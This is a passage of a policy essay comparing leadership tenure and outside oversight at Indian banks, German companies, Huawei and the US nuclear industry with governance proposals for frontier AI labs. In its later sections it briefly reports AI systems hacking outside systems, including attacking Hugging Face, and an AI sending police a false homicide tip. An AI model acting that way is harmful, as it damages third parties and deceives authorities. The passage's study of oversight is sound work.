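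The two cases show that a regulator can end a founder's tenure even when shareholders want the founder to stay, but they cannot show that the tenure rule makes banks safer. One came before the rule, and the other involved a financially healthy bank that would probably have survived either way. A fair test would compare lending, losses and share prices at banks whose chief executives were close to the limit in 2021 with those at similar banks whose chief executives were not. That would be difficult because India has few large private banks and the pandemic disrupted lending at the same time.

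### The cost of regular approval

By the summer of 2026, several Indian banks were losing chief executives well before they reached any legal limit. Business Standard's *Private bank CEO exits put board-management relationship under lens* (2026) reported that Sashidhar Jagdishan of HDFC Bank would not seek a third term and that the head of South Indian Bank had also declined reappointment. Sandeep Bakhshi of ICICI Bank had asked for two more years instead of the usual three.

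The experts it quoted disagreed about why. Aditya Mishra, who runs the recruitment firm CIEL HR, thought boards and managers increasingly disagreed about strategy. Vivek Iyer of the accountancy firm Grant Thornton Bharat thought regulation, disagreements and long periods of uncertainty had all contributed. He said some conflict between a strong board and its managers was healthy. He wanted the Reserve Bank to make tenures more predictable and decisions faster, and estimated that it could take nearly seven years to end the shortage of experienced candidates.

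AI labs should worry about this shortage more than banks should. India has many people who have run large parts of a bank, but only a few dozen people anywhere have run large parts of a frontier lab, and most of them work for a competitor.

The approval process can be quick when it has to be. HDFC Bank announced Jagdishan's decision less than two months before his term was due to end, too late to meet the four-month deadline for new names. The Reserve Bank approved his successor in 20 days, according to Kochuveedan. The bank therefore didn't need an interim leader, but the case also shows that a large institution can miss the deadline and still get its candidate approved.

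### A licence the regulator can withhold

A company needs a licence from the Reserve Bank to operate as a bank in India, so a bank that kept its founder in office in defiance of the regulator would risk its whole business. The Reserve Bank seldom has to withdraw a licence, because it can refuse a candidate, ask for other names or, as at Yes Bank, replace the board. Its 2021 circular also overrode earlier licence conditions that conflicted with the new limits, so existing banks could not claim an exemption.

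That is the main difference from the AI companies. Voting power like Zuckerberg's or Musk's would not keep a founder in a job that legally required a regulator's approval every three years.

AI law has mostly given governments power over products. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission require a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. China requires companies to register many public chatbots and submit them to a security assessment. Officials with these powers could informally press a lab to change its leader, but neither the Act nor the Chinese chatbot rules require a lab to get approval for its choice of chief executive. California's SB-53 relies on published safety frameworks and fines. Charity law gives the attorneys general of California and Delaware more influence over OpenAI's governance, but that influence does not extend to Meta or SpaceX.

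A government could create a closer equivalent by licensing training runs above a certain size and making approval of the lab's leader a condition of the licence. Hassabis and Zuckerberg would already be over India's 12-year limit, but Altman would not reach it until 2031, or Amodei until 2033. A review every three years would affect those two much sooner.

AI labs could also avoid licensing more easily than banks can. A bank needs branches, customers and deposits in the country that regulates it, while a lab can train a model in one country and sell access to it in another. India's tenure limits have a similar gap, since they do not cover foreign banks that operate there through branches. A lab's home government would therefore have to license it, or several countries with large markets would have to agree to refuse models from unlicensed labs.

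The more serious objection is that approval gives the state a say in who runs the lab. If the US government had held this power during Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department in 2026, it could have punished the company by refusing to approve another term for Amodei, without needing the supply-chain sanction that a court later found unlawful. The approving body would need some of the Federal Reserve's protection from politicians, published grounds for refusing a candidate, and a court that could hear an appeal before the leader's current term ran out.

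## German companies and Huawei: renewable terms and rotating chairs

German law sets a maximum term for the managers of every stock corporation but lets a second board inside the company renew it, whereas in India a regulator decides whether a bank's founder may keep running the bank. At Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and AI chips, senior executives take turns as chair every six months while the founder remains chief executive.

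### Two boards with separate members

A German stock corporation has a management board, which runs the business, and a supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. The Stock Corporation Act (official translation, juris) limits each appointment to five years. The supervisory board can renew an appointment any number of times, for up to five years at a time, but each renewal needs a new resolution, passed no earlier than a year before the term ends. The five-year limit still applied in 2026, according to Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026), which gives a six-year limit for an SE, a European type of company that German businesses can also adopt.

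Dismissing a manager early requires "grave cause". The act's examples are gross neglect of duty, inability to manage the company properly, and a vote of no confidence by the shareholders, unless the shareholders' reasons are plainly irrelevant. Governors of the Federal Reserve have similar protection, but the German act also settles who holds the job during a dispute. The dismissal takes effect at once and stands unless a court overturns it in a final ruling. The manager can still claim money under the employment contract.

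At a lab whose founder controls the shareholder votes, a vote of no confidence in the founder would never pass. The overseers would have to prove neglect or incapacity, or wait for the founder's term to end.

Nobody may sit on a German company's management and supervisory boards at the same time. A supervisory board member can stand in for a missing manager for up to a year, but has to stop supervising while doing so. Former managers of a listed company must wait two years before joining its supervisory board, unless shareholders with more than 25% of the votes nominate them. That exception is generous enough that Uday Kotak, with 26% of his bank, might have qualified. OpenAI has no such separation, since Altman is a director of the foundation that oversees his company.

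The head of a German management board also has less formal power than an American chief executive. By default, the board's members manage the company jointly. The company's by-laws can change this, but they cannot allow one member to override the majority.

### Employees as overseers

Employees elect none, a third or half of the supervisory board, depending mainly on the size of the workforce, according to the law firm Rose & Partner's *Appointment and Dismissal of the AG Supervisory Board in Germany*. The one-third rule generally starts above 500 employees in Germany and the one-half rule above 2,000. Where employees elect half the board, the chair has a second vote to break ties. If the two sides disagree on who should be chair, the shareholders' side can choose, so shareholders can still outvote employees.

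Employee representatives are not strictly independent, because many of them work for the managers they oversee. But the managers did not pick them, and they may hear about trouble before the rest of the board. At an AI lab, a researcher on the board could tell the other members about an alarming test result without waiting for the chief executive to do so. But the researcher would probably own equity in the lab, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. Employee seats would give the board better information, but would not necessarily make it more willing to confront the lab's leader.

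### What the supervisors can inspect and block

The supervisory board may not manage the company. It can inspect the books, hire its own experts and call a shareholders' meeting, and any member can demand a board meeting within two weeks. The by-laws or the board itself must list types of transaction that need the board's consent.

A lab could put training runs above a certain size on that list, along with large computing contracts and the internal use of a new model. This would give the overseers a clearer power over training than OpenAI's safety committee has. If the supervisors refuse consent, German managers can appeal to the shareholders, who can overrule the refusal with three quarters of the votes cast. Under the same rule, Musk could overrule a refusal at SpaceX alone, since he has about 82% of the votes, while Anthropic's founders, with roughly 57% of the general vote, would need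 other shareholders' support.

Shareholders also need three quarters of the votes cast to remove a supervisor they elected, unless the by-laws set a higher threshold. Supervisors' own terms can last about five years, nearly as long as the Thomson Reuters trustees' terms, but the act does not require companies to stagger them. A new majority shareholder could therefore replace every shareholder representative at a single meeting if their terms ended together.

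German law handles empty board seats better than most AI labs' arrangements do. If a supervisory board is short of members for more than three months, a court must appoint the missing members when the managers, a member of that board or any shareholder asks, and it can act sooner in urgent cases. Under a similar rule, a court might have filled the vacant seat at Anthropic and the emptied board at Ben & Jerry's.

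### Five-year terms in practice

A friendly supervisory board can give managers a new term before the old one is due to end. In July 2012 Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld a supervisory board's decision to reappoint two managers immediately after they had given up their posts by agreement (judgment reproduced by Omnilex, 2012). According to the law firm Görg, some lawyers had regarded this as an illegal way around the one-year window for renewals.

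Suppose a lab's chief executive starts a five-year term in January 2027. If the overseers could renew it only in the final year, they would have to wait until 2031. Under the German ruling, they could reappoint the chief executive in January 2029 for a term ending in January 2034. Overseers about to lose their seats could therefore leave their successors with a chief executive whom the new overseers could dismiss only for grave cause.

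The commission that writes Germany's corporate governance code discourages early reappointment except in special circumstances, and recommends first terms of no more than three years. Companies may depart from its recommendations if they disclose and explain the departure, according to Frankfurt School's *Corporate Governance in Germany* (2025). A lab that wanted a firm end date would need to put the renewal window in its charter, with no exception for leaders who resign and are then reappointed.

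Actual tenures can be much longer or shorter than five years. Markus Braun ran the payments company Wirecard from 2002 to 2020, which required at least four appointments under the five-year maximum. Volkswagen's supervisory board extended Herbert Diess's contract in 2021 to October 2025, then replaced him in September 2022. The company described his exit as a mutual agreement, so it did not have to prove grave cause. German managers often leave this way, usually with a payment, and the legal protection mostly determines how good a settlement they can get. These two cases show that the five-year rule does not guarantee regular turnover or a secure term, though they do not establish how long managers typically serve.

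### Volkswagen

Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution during the test. American regulators exposed the fraud on 18 September 2015. Martin Winterkorn, chief executive since 2007, resigned five days later. The scandal cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion.

Employees held half of the 20 seats on Volkswagen's supervisory board. The Porsche and Piëch families controlled just over half of the shareholder votes, and the state of Lower Saxony had 20%. Volkswagen maintained that its supervisors learned of the cheating when the public did. Ferdinand Piëch, who had chaired the supervisory board until April 2015, later told investigators that he had warned several colleagues that spring about a problem in the United States, but they denied it.

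Even without a warning, the supervisors could have sent in their own experts. Researchers had measured very high emissions from Volkswagen diesels on American roads in 2014, and regulators there had pressed the company for an explanation for more than a year. But the supervisors depended on managers to tell them that this was more than a technical dispute, and Volkswagen staff were misleading the regulators as well.

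The supervisors did fight over Winterkorn that year, though apparently not about emissions. Piëch tried to force him out in April, but the employees' representatives and Lower Saxony backed Winterkorn, and Piëch resigned. On 2 September a committee of the supervisory board proposed keeping Winterkorn until the end of 2018. The next day Volkswagen admitted to American regulators that it had used the software. The full board was due to vote on the extension on 25 September.

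This case suggests that a renewal date may not be enough to make overseers look hard at a leader. Volkswagen's supervisors could have refused to renew Winterkorn's contract, but they were about to extend it because the most important fact about his tenure had not reached them. An AI lab's overseers could make the same mistake if they voted on a chief executive's renewal before seeing the latest safety test results.

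Volkswagen afterwards created a management board post for integrity and legal affairs, and its settlement with American prosecutors added an outside monitor for three years. But the new chairman of the supervisory board, Hans Dieter Pötsch, had been finance chief since 2003. He could skip the two-year wait because the families held far more than the 25% of votes needed for an exception. He therefore oversaw the inquiry into a period when he had been one of the managers.

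### Wirecard

Wirecard was one of Germany's 30 leading listed companies when it collapsed in June 2020. It admitted that €1.9 billion, supposedly in bank accounts in the Philippines, probably did not exist. Prosecutors later charged its former chief executive, Markus Braun, with fraud, which he denied.

Wirecard's supervisors had far more warning than Volkswagen's. The *Financial Times* reported suspicions of false accounting at Wirecard's Asian operations in January 2019 and published internal documents that October. The supervisory board then hired the accountancy firm KPMG for a special audit. On 28 April 2020 KPMG reported that it could not verify most of the profits Wirecard attributed to business with outside partners between 2016 and 2018, because it had not received the necessary documents. The supervisors reduced Braun's duties but kept him as chief executive. Seven weeks after KPMG's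 report, the company disclosed that the money was missing.

They had some reasons to hesitate. Wirecard's regular auditor, EY, had approved the accounts for years. Germany's financial regulator had temporarily banned investors from betting against the shares and filed a criminal complaint against journalists. Missing documents also did not prove fraud. Still, Wirecard had no audit committee until 2019 and no employee representatives on its supervisory board, so it lacked two of the usual ways for a board to learn bad news without relying on the chief executive.

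The same problem could easily come up at an AI lab. Evaluators might report that managers had withheld the records they needed to judge a model, without finding that the model was dangerous. If the overseers had to prove danger before stopping the work, managers would gain by withholding records. A lab could remove that incentive by letting the overseers stop the work when a review is incomplete.

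In 2021, Germany made audit committees compulsory for listed companies and other "public-interest" entities such as banks. One supervisor must now have expertise in accounting and another in auditing. Members of the audit committee can also get information, through its chair, directly from the heads of departments such as internal control and risk management. This goes further than the Indian rules on directors' access to staff.

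A lab should not copy the German reform's requirement that the audit committee promptly tell the management board whenever it obtains information this way. A head of safety testing might be much less frank if they knew that the chief executive would soon hear about the conversation.

### Huawei's rotating chairs

Huawei has changed its leader on a schedule since the early 2010s without replacing its founder, Ren Zhengfei. At first, three "rotating acting CEOs" worked under Ren and took turns leading for six months each, according to Fortune's *Huawei has been far from silent* (2013). They were Guo Ping, Eric Xu and Ken Hu (Li, *Huawei promotes founder's daughter*). Ren thought a group would be more effective than one chief executive handling everything. Those who were off duty remained among the company's core decision-makers, according to Converge Digest's *Huawei adopts rotating CEO structure*.

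In March 2018 Huawei replaced its rotating chief executives with rotating chairs. Ren became the only chief executive, and the company also has a permanent chairman, Liang Hua (Caixin, *Huawei Rings Up Top-Level Management Changes*, 2018). The rotating chair leads the board and its executive committee for six months (Huawei, *Notice on Rotating Chair Tenure*, 2026). David Wang, also known as Wang Tao, replaced Hu in the rotation in April 2026 (Caixin, *Huawei Names Wang Tao Vice Chairman in Leadership Reshuffle*, 2026). Xu followed him on 1 October and will serve until the end of March 2027 (Telecompaper, *Xu appointed as Huawei's rotating chairman*, 2026). The third member of the rotation is Ren's daughter, Meng Wanzhou. Each member waits a year between terms.

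Huawei says it uses this arrangement because its fate "cannot be tied to any single individual" (Huawei's *Corporate Governance*). Employees have some say in who takes part. About 169,000 current and retired staff own the company, according to Huawei's *Corporate Fact Sheet*. Those with voting rights elect up to 115 representatives for five years, with one vote per share. The representatives, with one vote each, then elect the board of directors and a separate supervisory board (Huawei's *Shareholders & Representatives*).

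The legal scholar Colin Hawes argues in *Why is Huawei So Strange?* that this system favours senior managers. He infers that 32 of the 115 seats go to them automatically, and they probably hold more shares because Huawei allots shares partly by seniority. Two other academics have suggested that Huawei may really belong to the state, because a trade union committee formally holds almost all the shares. Hawes replies that the union holds them only as a nominee. He finds no credible evidence that outsiders choose the directors, though he thinks the government may influence the company in other ways.

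Huawei's supervisory board resembles a German one in form but is much less separate from management. Its members attended every meeting of the board of directors in 2025, though they could not vote. Its chairman, Guo Ping, moved there straight from the rotating chairmanship in 2022, and Ren's brother, Ren Shulu, is one of its executive members. They know the company well, but they would have to judge decisions made by friends, relatives or themselves.

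### Ren's veto

Ren kept a veto when he introduced rotating chairs. In an interview published by Huawei (2019), the board's chief secretary, Jiang Xisheng, said the veto covered capital increases, changes to the capital structure, amendments to the main governance documents, and nominations to both boards. Jiang added that Ren could not make these decisions alone and would use the veto only if he had to.

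Ren may rarely need to use his veto. If the representatives know that he can reject a candidate, they have little reason to propose anyone he dislikes. He could also block an amendment that would remove the veto. Hawes concludes that the veto gives Ren "potentially ultimate control". According to insiders cited in Firstpost's *Huawei's side businesses keep it all in the family*, he "retains absolute authority".

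Ren Zhengfei's power at Huawei does not come from his shares, which made up 1.14% of the company in 2019 and about 0.59% at the end of 2025. In September 2025 he signed the appointment that put Richard Yu in charge of AI strategy, according to Yicai's *Huawei Entrusts Richard Yu With Another Executive Role to Oversee AI Strategy*. *Huawei's Ren Zhengfei on Trump* (Stan, 2026) reports that he was still speaking for Huawei in the *New York Times* in November 2026, in his eighties.

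The rotation spreads some power among the chairs, who run the board, gain experience of the whole company and can take over from one another quickly. But Fortune speculated in 2013 that the three executives might be in training to succeed Ren "someday soon". Two of them have since left the rotation, and Ren is still chief executive. No public dispute has shown whether the chairs could overrule him on something important, so the rotation looks more like a way for a founder to delegate than a limit on his tenure.

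### Continuity under American sanctions

The United States began cutting Huawei off from American technology in May 2019 and tightened the restrictions the next year. Huawei's revenue fell from about 891 billion yuan in 2020 to 637 billion in 2021, then recovered to 880.9 billion in 2025. That year it spent 192.3 billion yuan on research and development, almost 40% more than its annual average over the past decade.

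Changing the chair every six months evidently did not stop Huawei from sticking to an expensive long-term plan. Whether the rotation helped is less clear. Ren and Xu stayed throughout, China offered a large home market, and the government wanted domestic alternatives to American chips. Any of these could explain the recovery without the rotation.

Huawei's chip plans are similar evidence. The company used to be secretive about its data-centre chips but now publishes detailed plans for them (TechInsights' *Huawei's Datacenter Chip Roadmap* (2026)). The plan that Xu presented in September 2025 runs to late 2028, so the chair will change about six times before it ends. Xu has already returned to the post. However, Huawei will produce less than 4% of Nvidia's AI computing power in 2026, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Stan cites. American limits on chipmaking equipment probably explain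 much more of that gap than Huawei's board structure does.

### Multi-year plans at an AI lab

A frontier lab may sign computing contracts years before it trains the models that will use them. Its leadership would change at very different points in that process under the German and Huawei systems.

| | German stock corporation | Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the post | Up to five years, renewable | Six months, then a year's wait |
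| Scheduled decisions or handovers during a three-year hardware plan | Usually one or none | Five or six |
| Where the leader goes afterwards | Out of the company, or onto the supervisory board after two years | Back to the board until the next turn |
| Who provides continuity | The supervisory board and the other managers | The same small group, with Ren above it |

German terms suit long projects better. A chief executive could order the hardware, train a model on it and answer for the result before the term ended. But the lab would have committed most of the spending by the time the overseers voted on renewal, and a new chief executive would inherit those commitments. The German consent list is therefore as important for a lab as the five-year term, because it lets overseers object before managers sign a contract.

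Six-month turns as chair would make it harder to tell who was responsible for a model. One chair might approve a training run in March, a second might receive worrying test results in October, and a third might release the model the following April. A new chair could be more sceptical of the model than the one who started it. But all three would expect to work under one another again within a year or so, so each would have a reason to go along with a colleague's project.

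Huawei avoids some of this confusion because Ren stays in charge while the chairs rotate. A lab that copied the whole arrangement would therefore keep its founder in charge. If it copied only the six-month turns, nobody would be responsible for a model from start to finish. Rotation would work better for a narrower job, such as chairing the meetings that review safety tests, as long as the people taking turns did not also run the projects under review.

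## Nuclear power and the AI standards body: oversight from outside the company

Germany's supervisors and Huawei's rotating chairs are part of the companies they oversee. Since 1979, American nuclear utilities have also accepted inspections by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they jointly own. INPO cannot close a plant or dismiss anyone, but in early 1988 one of its letters helped push out the two top executives of a large utility. The leading AI companies are now designing a shared body and have promised the White House they will hire outside auditors.

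### Inspections, grades and insurance

The utilities founded INPO the year a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Another serious accident at any company's plant could have turned the public and the government against all of them. In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees describes the result as a surprising success for self-regulation.

INPO does badly on the tests of who appoints the overseers and who pays them. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), member utilities elect its board every year, and the board chooses its president. At the time of the report, all 14 directors were utility chief executives or presidents. Members' dues covered most of INPO's $81.6 million budget, and about a third of its technical staff were on loan from the industry.

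Its access to information is much better. Every two years or so, a team of 15 to 20 people visits each plant. They watch crews train on a simulator and examine maintenance, radiation protection and leadership. Some of them operate reactors for other utilities, so they know what problems to look for.

Each plant then gets a grade from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a substantially reduced safety margin). The grades grew out of a 1983 workshop at which INPO gave the industry's chief executives indicators for each plant, including an overall assessment. By 2007 INPO was delivering each grade privately to the plant's chief executive. But staff from other utilities had taken part in the inspection, so a bad grade was probably hard to hide from the rest of the industry.

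If a company does not respond, INPO can go to its chief executive and then to its board. As a last step, INPO can suspend the company's membership, which it had never done by 2007. A suspended utility would find it harder to get insurance. The utilities' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, can read INPO's reports and checks them for anything that might affect whether it should cover a plant. The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the plants and can close them, and the utilities never expected INPO to replace it.

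### Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric ran the Peach Bottom plant on the Susquehanna River in Pennsylvania. In December 1984, INPO's inspectors found clear signs of decline and told the company's chief executive, James Everett, and its president, John Austin. A year later they gave the plant a grade of 5. INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to Everett that standards were "unacceptably low", and sent another letter because the company's managers had been so defensive. In October 1986 the inspectors saw some improvement and raised the grade to 4. Pate later described these events in a letter to the company's board, and Austin (1988) forwarded that letter to the NRC.

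On 24 March 1987 the NRC heard that operators were sleeping in the control room, and a week later it ordered the plant to shut down. Operators had been dozing on night shifts for at least five months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed*, so they had started by about the time INPO raised the plant's grade.

The tip came from outsiders who worked those shifts, six General Electric engineers whom the company had put in the control room late in 1986 to make the operators more professional. The engineers first complained to managers, and when that had no effect they went to the NRC.

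Philadelphia Electric blamed the plant's staff, while INPO blamed headquarters. In August 1987 Pate told a committee of the company's board that the company's approach to running nuclear plants had not fundamentally changed. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) reported that the NRC's chairman rebuked the company's executives the next month and ruled out an early restart. INPO again rated the plant a 5. When its inspectors presented their findings in October, Everett asked why they were telling him about these problems, since the company had just reorganised. In December Austin resisted showing INPO the company's interviews with staff. INPO eventually read them and found that one witness had described everyone in the control room asleep at once.

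Pate addressed his letter of 11 January 1988 to the board committee instead of to Everett. He called the situation "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and wrote that the company's habit of playing down problems started with its highest managers. He added that the company had punished operators and plant managers but apparently nobody at headquarters. He asked the company to send copies of the letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the heads of the NRC.

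Austin sent the letter to the NRC on 29 January and claimed in an accompanying note that it raised "no new substantive issues". Four days later the company announced that he would retire early, which an NRC record describes as a response to the letter. On 7 March the company named a new president and announced that Everett would retire too, according to the NRC's *Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO) Nuclear Management Update*. The NRC did not give the plant permission to restart until April 1989. The shutdown cost the company about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

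### What gave the letter its force

INPO had been telling Everett and Austin much the same for three years. By January 1988, though, the plant had been shut for nine months and the NRC was in no hurry to reopen it. The letter also reached others with their own reasons to act: the insurer, which could reconsider its cover; the co-owners, who were paying for a plant that produced no electricity; and the directors, who could replace the executives because no founder controlled the shareholder votes.

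INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because the NRC had already rejected the company's explanation and might not have allowed a restart until Everett and Austin left. In a later assessment, the NRC found that the company produced a full recovery plan only after "considerable prodding" from the agency and other outsiders.

The commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered INPO as a model for drilling companies. It noted that nuclear operators depend completely on government permission to operate, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*. The commission's co-chairman wanted any such body for oil to supplement strong federal regulation, Claims Journal (2010) reported. Peach Bottom supports this view, because INPO understood the management problem two years before the shutdown but only the NRC could stop the reactor.

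The case also suggests that periodic inspections miss what people on the night shift see. AI labs have a similar problem. In September 2026, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The permanent outside evaluators that Altman and Amodei have promised could do what the General Electric engineers did, but they would need someone to call who could stop the work.

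Pate was wary of too much oversight, however. After the shutdown, Philadelphia Electric planned to put quality inspectors on every shift, enlarge its review board, hire outside experts to advise the directors, and set up more groups to evaluate all of their work. Pate thought these measures together would undermine the managers who were directly responsible for safety. AI labs could have the same problem if project leaders started to treat safety as the auditors' job.

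### The safety record and the secrecy

American nuclear plants improved after INPO began. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91%, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns. Radiation doses and industrial accident rates had fallen to about a seventh of their earlier levels.

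These are INPO's own figures, and researchers cannot use them to isolate its effect. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and plants earned more money when they ran more of the time. Every American nuclear operator joined INPO, so researchers have no non-members for comparison.

The grades also did not reflect at least one serious problem. By 2007 INPO had not given any plant a 5 for more than a decade, even though workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel.

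Outsiders can't check how often this happens, because INPO and its members keep the reports confidential. INPO encourages plants to let the NRC read them, but people who live near a plant don't learn whether it got a 1 or a 4. Secrecy probably makes staff more candid with inspectors. But because of it, INPO's warnings about Peach Bottom went for years mainly to Everett and Austin, who had the most to lose from repeating them.

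*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) article by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, suggests that an AI body issue public ratings, confidential findings for each lab, and classified reports on dangerous capabilities. The public would then know that a lab had done badly without learning how to misuse its model.

### A FINRA for AI

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body for frontier AI modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). The industry funds FINRA to oversee American brokers, and a federal agency supervises it. Unlike the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), FINRA can bar individuals, including executives, from the industry.

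Under Hassabis's plan, labs would submit a model up to 30 days before release, and the standards body would test it for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and would later be required to release a model in the United States. Hassabis expects most of the money to come from the industry. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

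The partners disagree on how much power to give an overseer. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the companies' policy papers. Anthropic wants a new agency that could block a release if it posed a significant risk of catastrophe. Google would have labs certify their own models to an industry-funded body, and does not propose a discretionary power to block them. OpenAI wants to build up the government's existing testing centre but doesn't address whether the centre could halt a release. Meta, which is not one of the partners, rejects any review before release and argues that even a month's delay could make the country lose its lead.

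Nguyen and colleagues also want labs to guarantee evaluators access to models that are still internal, as OpenAI's agents were when they attacked Hugging Face. Today evaluators mostly see what a company chooses to show them, under a non-disclosure agreement, one release at a time.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump published a one-page agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred name for AI. The chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed it, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, lists its four recommendations:

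- internal controls that track dangerous abilities and check a model's alignment
- a dedicated team to manage those controls
- an outside auditor to verify that they work
- an independent board committee to oversee the team and review the auditor's reports.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

On 3 December, the companies agreed on a set of deadlines. Each is due to form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for the controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will "aim" for its board committee to meet by then to review compliance, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors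 have no deadline for finishing their work.

The White House described the minimum standards as "internal", which suggests that each company will write its own. An auditor could then confirm that a lab had followed its rules even if those rules were very weak. The board committees will probably vary widely too. Anthropic could fill its committee with directors the trust elects, but at SpaceX and Meta the founder could replace any member who caused trouble.

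The government may yet demand more. Its AI task force must report on the technology's risks and also prevent "overregulation", two jobs that could conflict (Deccan Chronicle, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*, 2026). In October, after Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, the task force told AI companies that reporting such incidents and repairing the harm was "not optional". *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) called this a striking claim of federal authority so soon after Trump had endorsed voluntary oversight.

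### What each body can do

| Body | Who appoints it | Who pays | What it may see | Can it stop the work? | Can it unseat a leader? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Member utilities elect its board | Members, mostly through dues | Plants and headquarters, on regular visits | No, but the NRC can close a plant | No, but it can appeal to the company's board |
| AI standards body, on Hassabis's plan | Not settled | Mostly the industry | Models, up to 30 days before release | Unclear, though taking part would become a condition of release | No such power proposed |
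| Accord safety team | The company | The company | Whatever managers allow | No such power announced | No |
| Accord auditor | The company | The company | Safety controls, on terms not yet public | No such power announced | No |
| Accord board committee | The company's board | The company | The team's work and the auditor's reports | No such power announced | Not alone, since that normally takes the full board |

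INPO could not remove Everett, but it assessed the company's leadership as well as its reactors and reported its findings to directors who could act on them. An AI standards body could do the same for a lab whose chief executive had a fixed term, assessing the lab's management a few months before the renewal vote so that directors would not have to rely on the chief executive's own account. Such an assessment might work at OpenAI or Anthropic, but probably not at Meta or SpaceX.

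None of the AI plans includes an insurer. American law requires nuclear operators to carry insurance, which gives insurers an influence over operators that no company has over an AI lab. A government could create similar pressure by requiring labs to insure against serious harm and letting insurers read the auditor's reports, though insurers would struggle to price coverage for a catastrophe that has never happened.

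### Standards and auditors without a regulator

Gadinis (2026), a law professor at Berkeley, argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* against giving oversight of AI labs to a new government agency. He cites *Trump v. Slaughter*, a June 2026 Supreme Court decision that left every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answerable to the White House. The president could dismiss an AI regulator at will, and so could pressure it to spare one lab or punish another.

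Gadinis proposes that an independent body write the standards and that outside auditors check whether labs meet them. He thinks companies already have many of the necessary internal procedures. Microsoft's internal review of sensitive uses, for example, has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019. But nobody independent verifies that companies follow their own procedures.

His precedent is accounting. In 1973 accountants' professional bodies set up an international committee to write standards, and they ran it themselves for 25 years. The American securities regulator then refused to recognise the standards unless the committee changed. From 2001 the people who wrote the standards worked full time, gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board but has had no other power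 over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards.

This design would do better on appointment and pay than a body the labs ran themselves. But accounting took 28 years to adopt it, and reformed only because a government agency could withhold recognition. Government would probably have to put similar pressure on the AI companies, and much sooner.

Auditing also has a mixed record. Wirecard's auditors failed for years to notice that money the company reported in bank accounts was not there, and auditing AI would be harder than checking a bank balance. Nguyen and colleagues warn that there is no settled science of testing frontier models, and that a model's certificate can go out of date when the model changes. They propose certifying a lab's processes and continuous monitoring instead, which is close to what Gadinis wants auditors to check. This would show whether a lab had done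 what it promised, even if nobody could be sure that the model was safe.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an overseer comes to serve the industry it is supposed to restrain. Critics have made this accusation about nuclear regulation for decades. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the Washington watchdog group POGO, quotes a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". The NRC had not stopped regulating entirely, since it closed the Peach Bottom plant that same year. But it acted only after a tip, and one commissioner abstained from the restart vote because he had once sat on the board of Philadelphia Electric, the plant's operator.

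Financial conflicts of interest are the obvious danger at an AI standards body. Nguyen and colleagues compare labs that fund their own evaluators to companies that paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA's rules require public members of its board to outnumber industry members, but public members can develop conflicts of interest too.

The CFR article therefore proposes that AI companies not fund the people who define what counts as safe. Labs would pay for shared testing tools, and research institutes and nonprofits would run the tests. Labs would also have to commit to both funding and access for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either after a bad result. The shortage of people who can test frontier models may be harder to solve, because most of them work for the labs.

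An industry body can also be too hard on small companies. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He has an obvious commercial interest, but his concern about who writes the rules is reasonable. A month of testing that OpenAI could easily manage might be a serious burden for a small competitor.

Nuclear utilities rarely competed for customers in the 1980s, so INPO's members had less reason to misuse their inspector than AI labs would. A disaster at one AI lab would hurt them all, but each lab would also gain from a rival's delay. A lab executive on the standards body's board might therefore want lenient treatment for their own lab's model and a very long review for a rival's.

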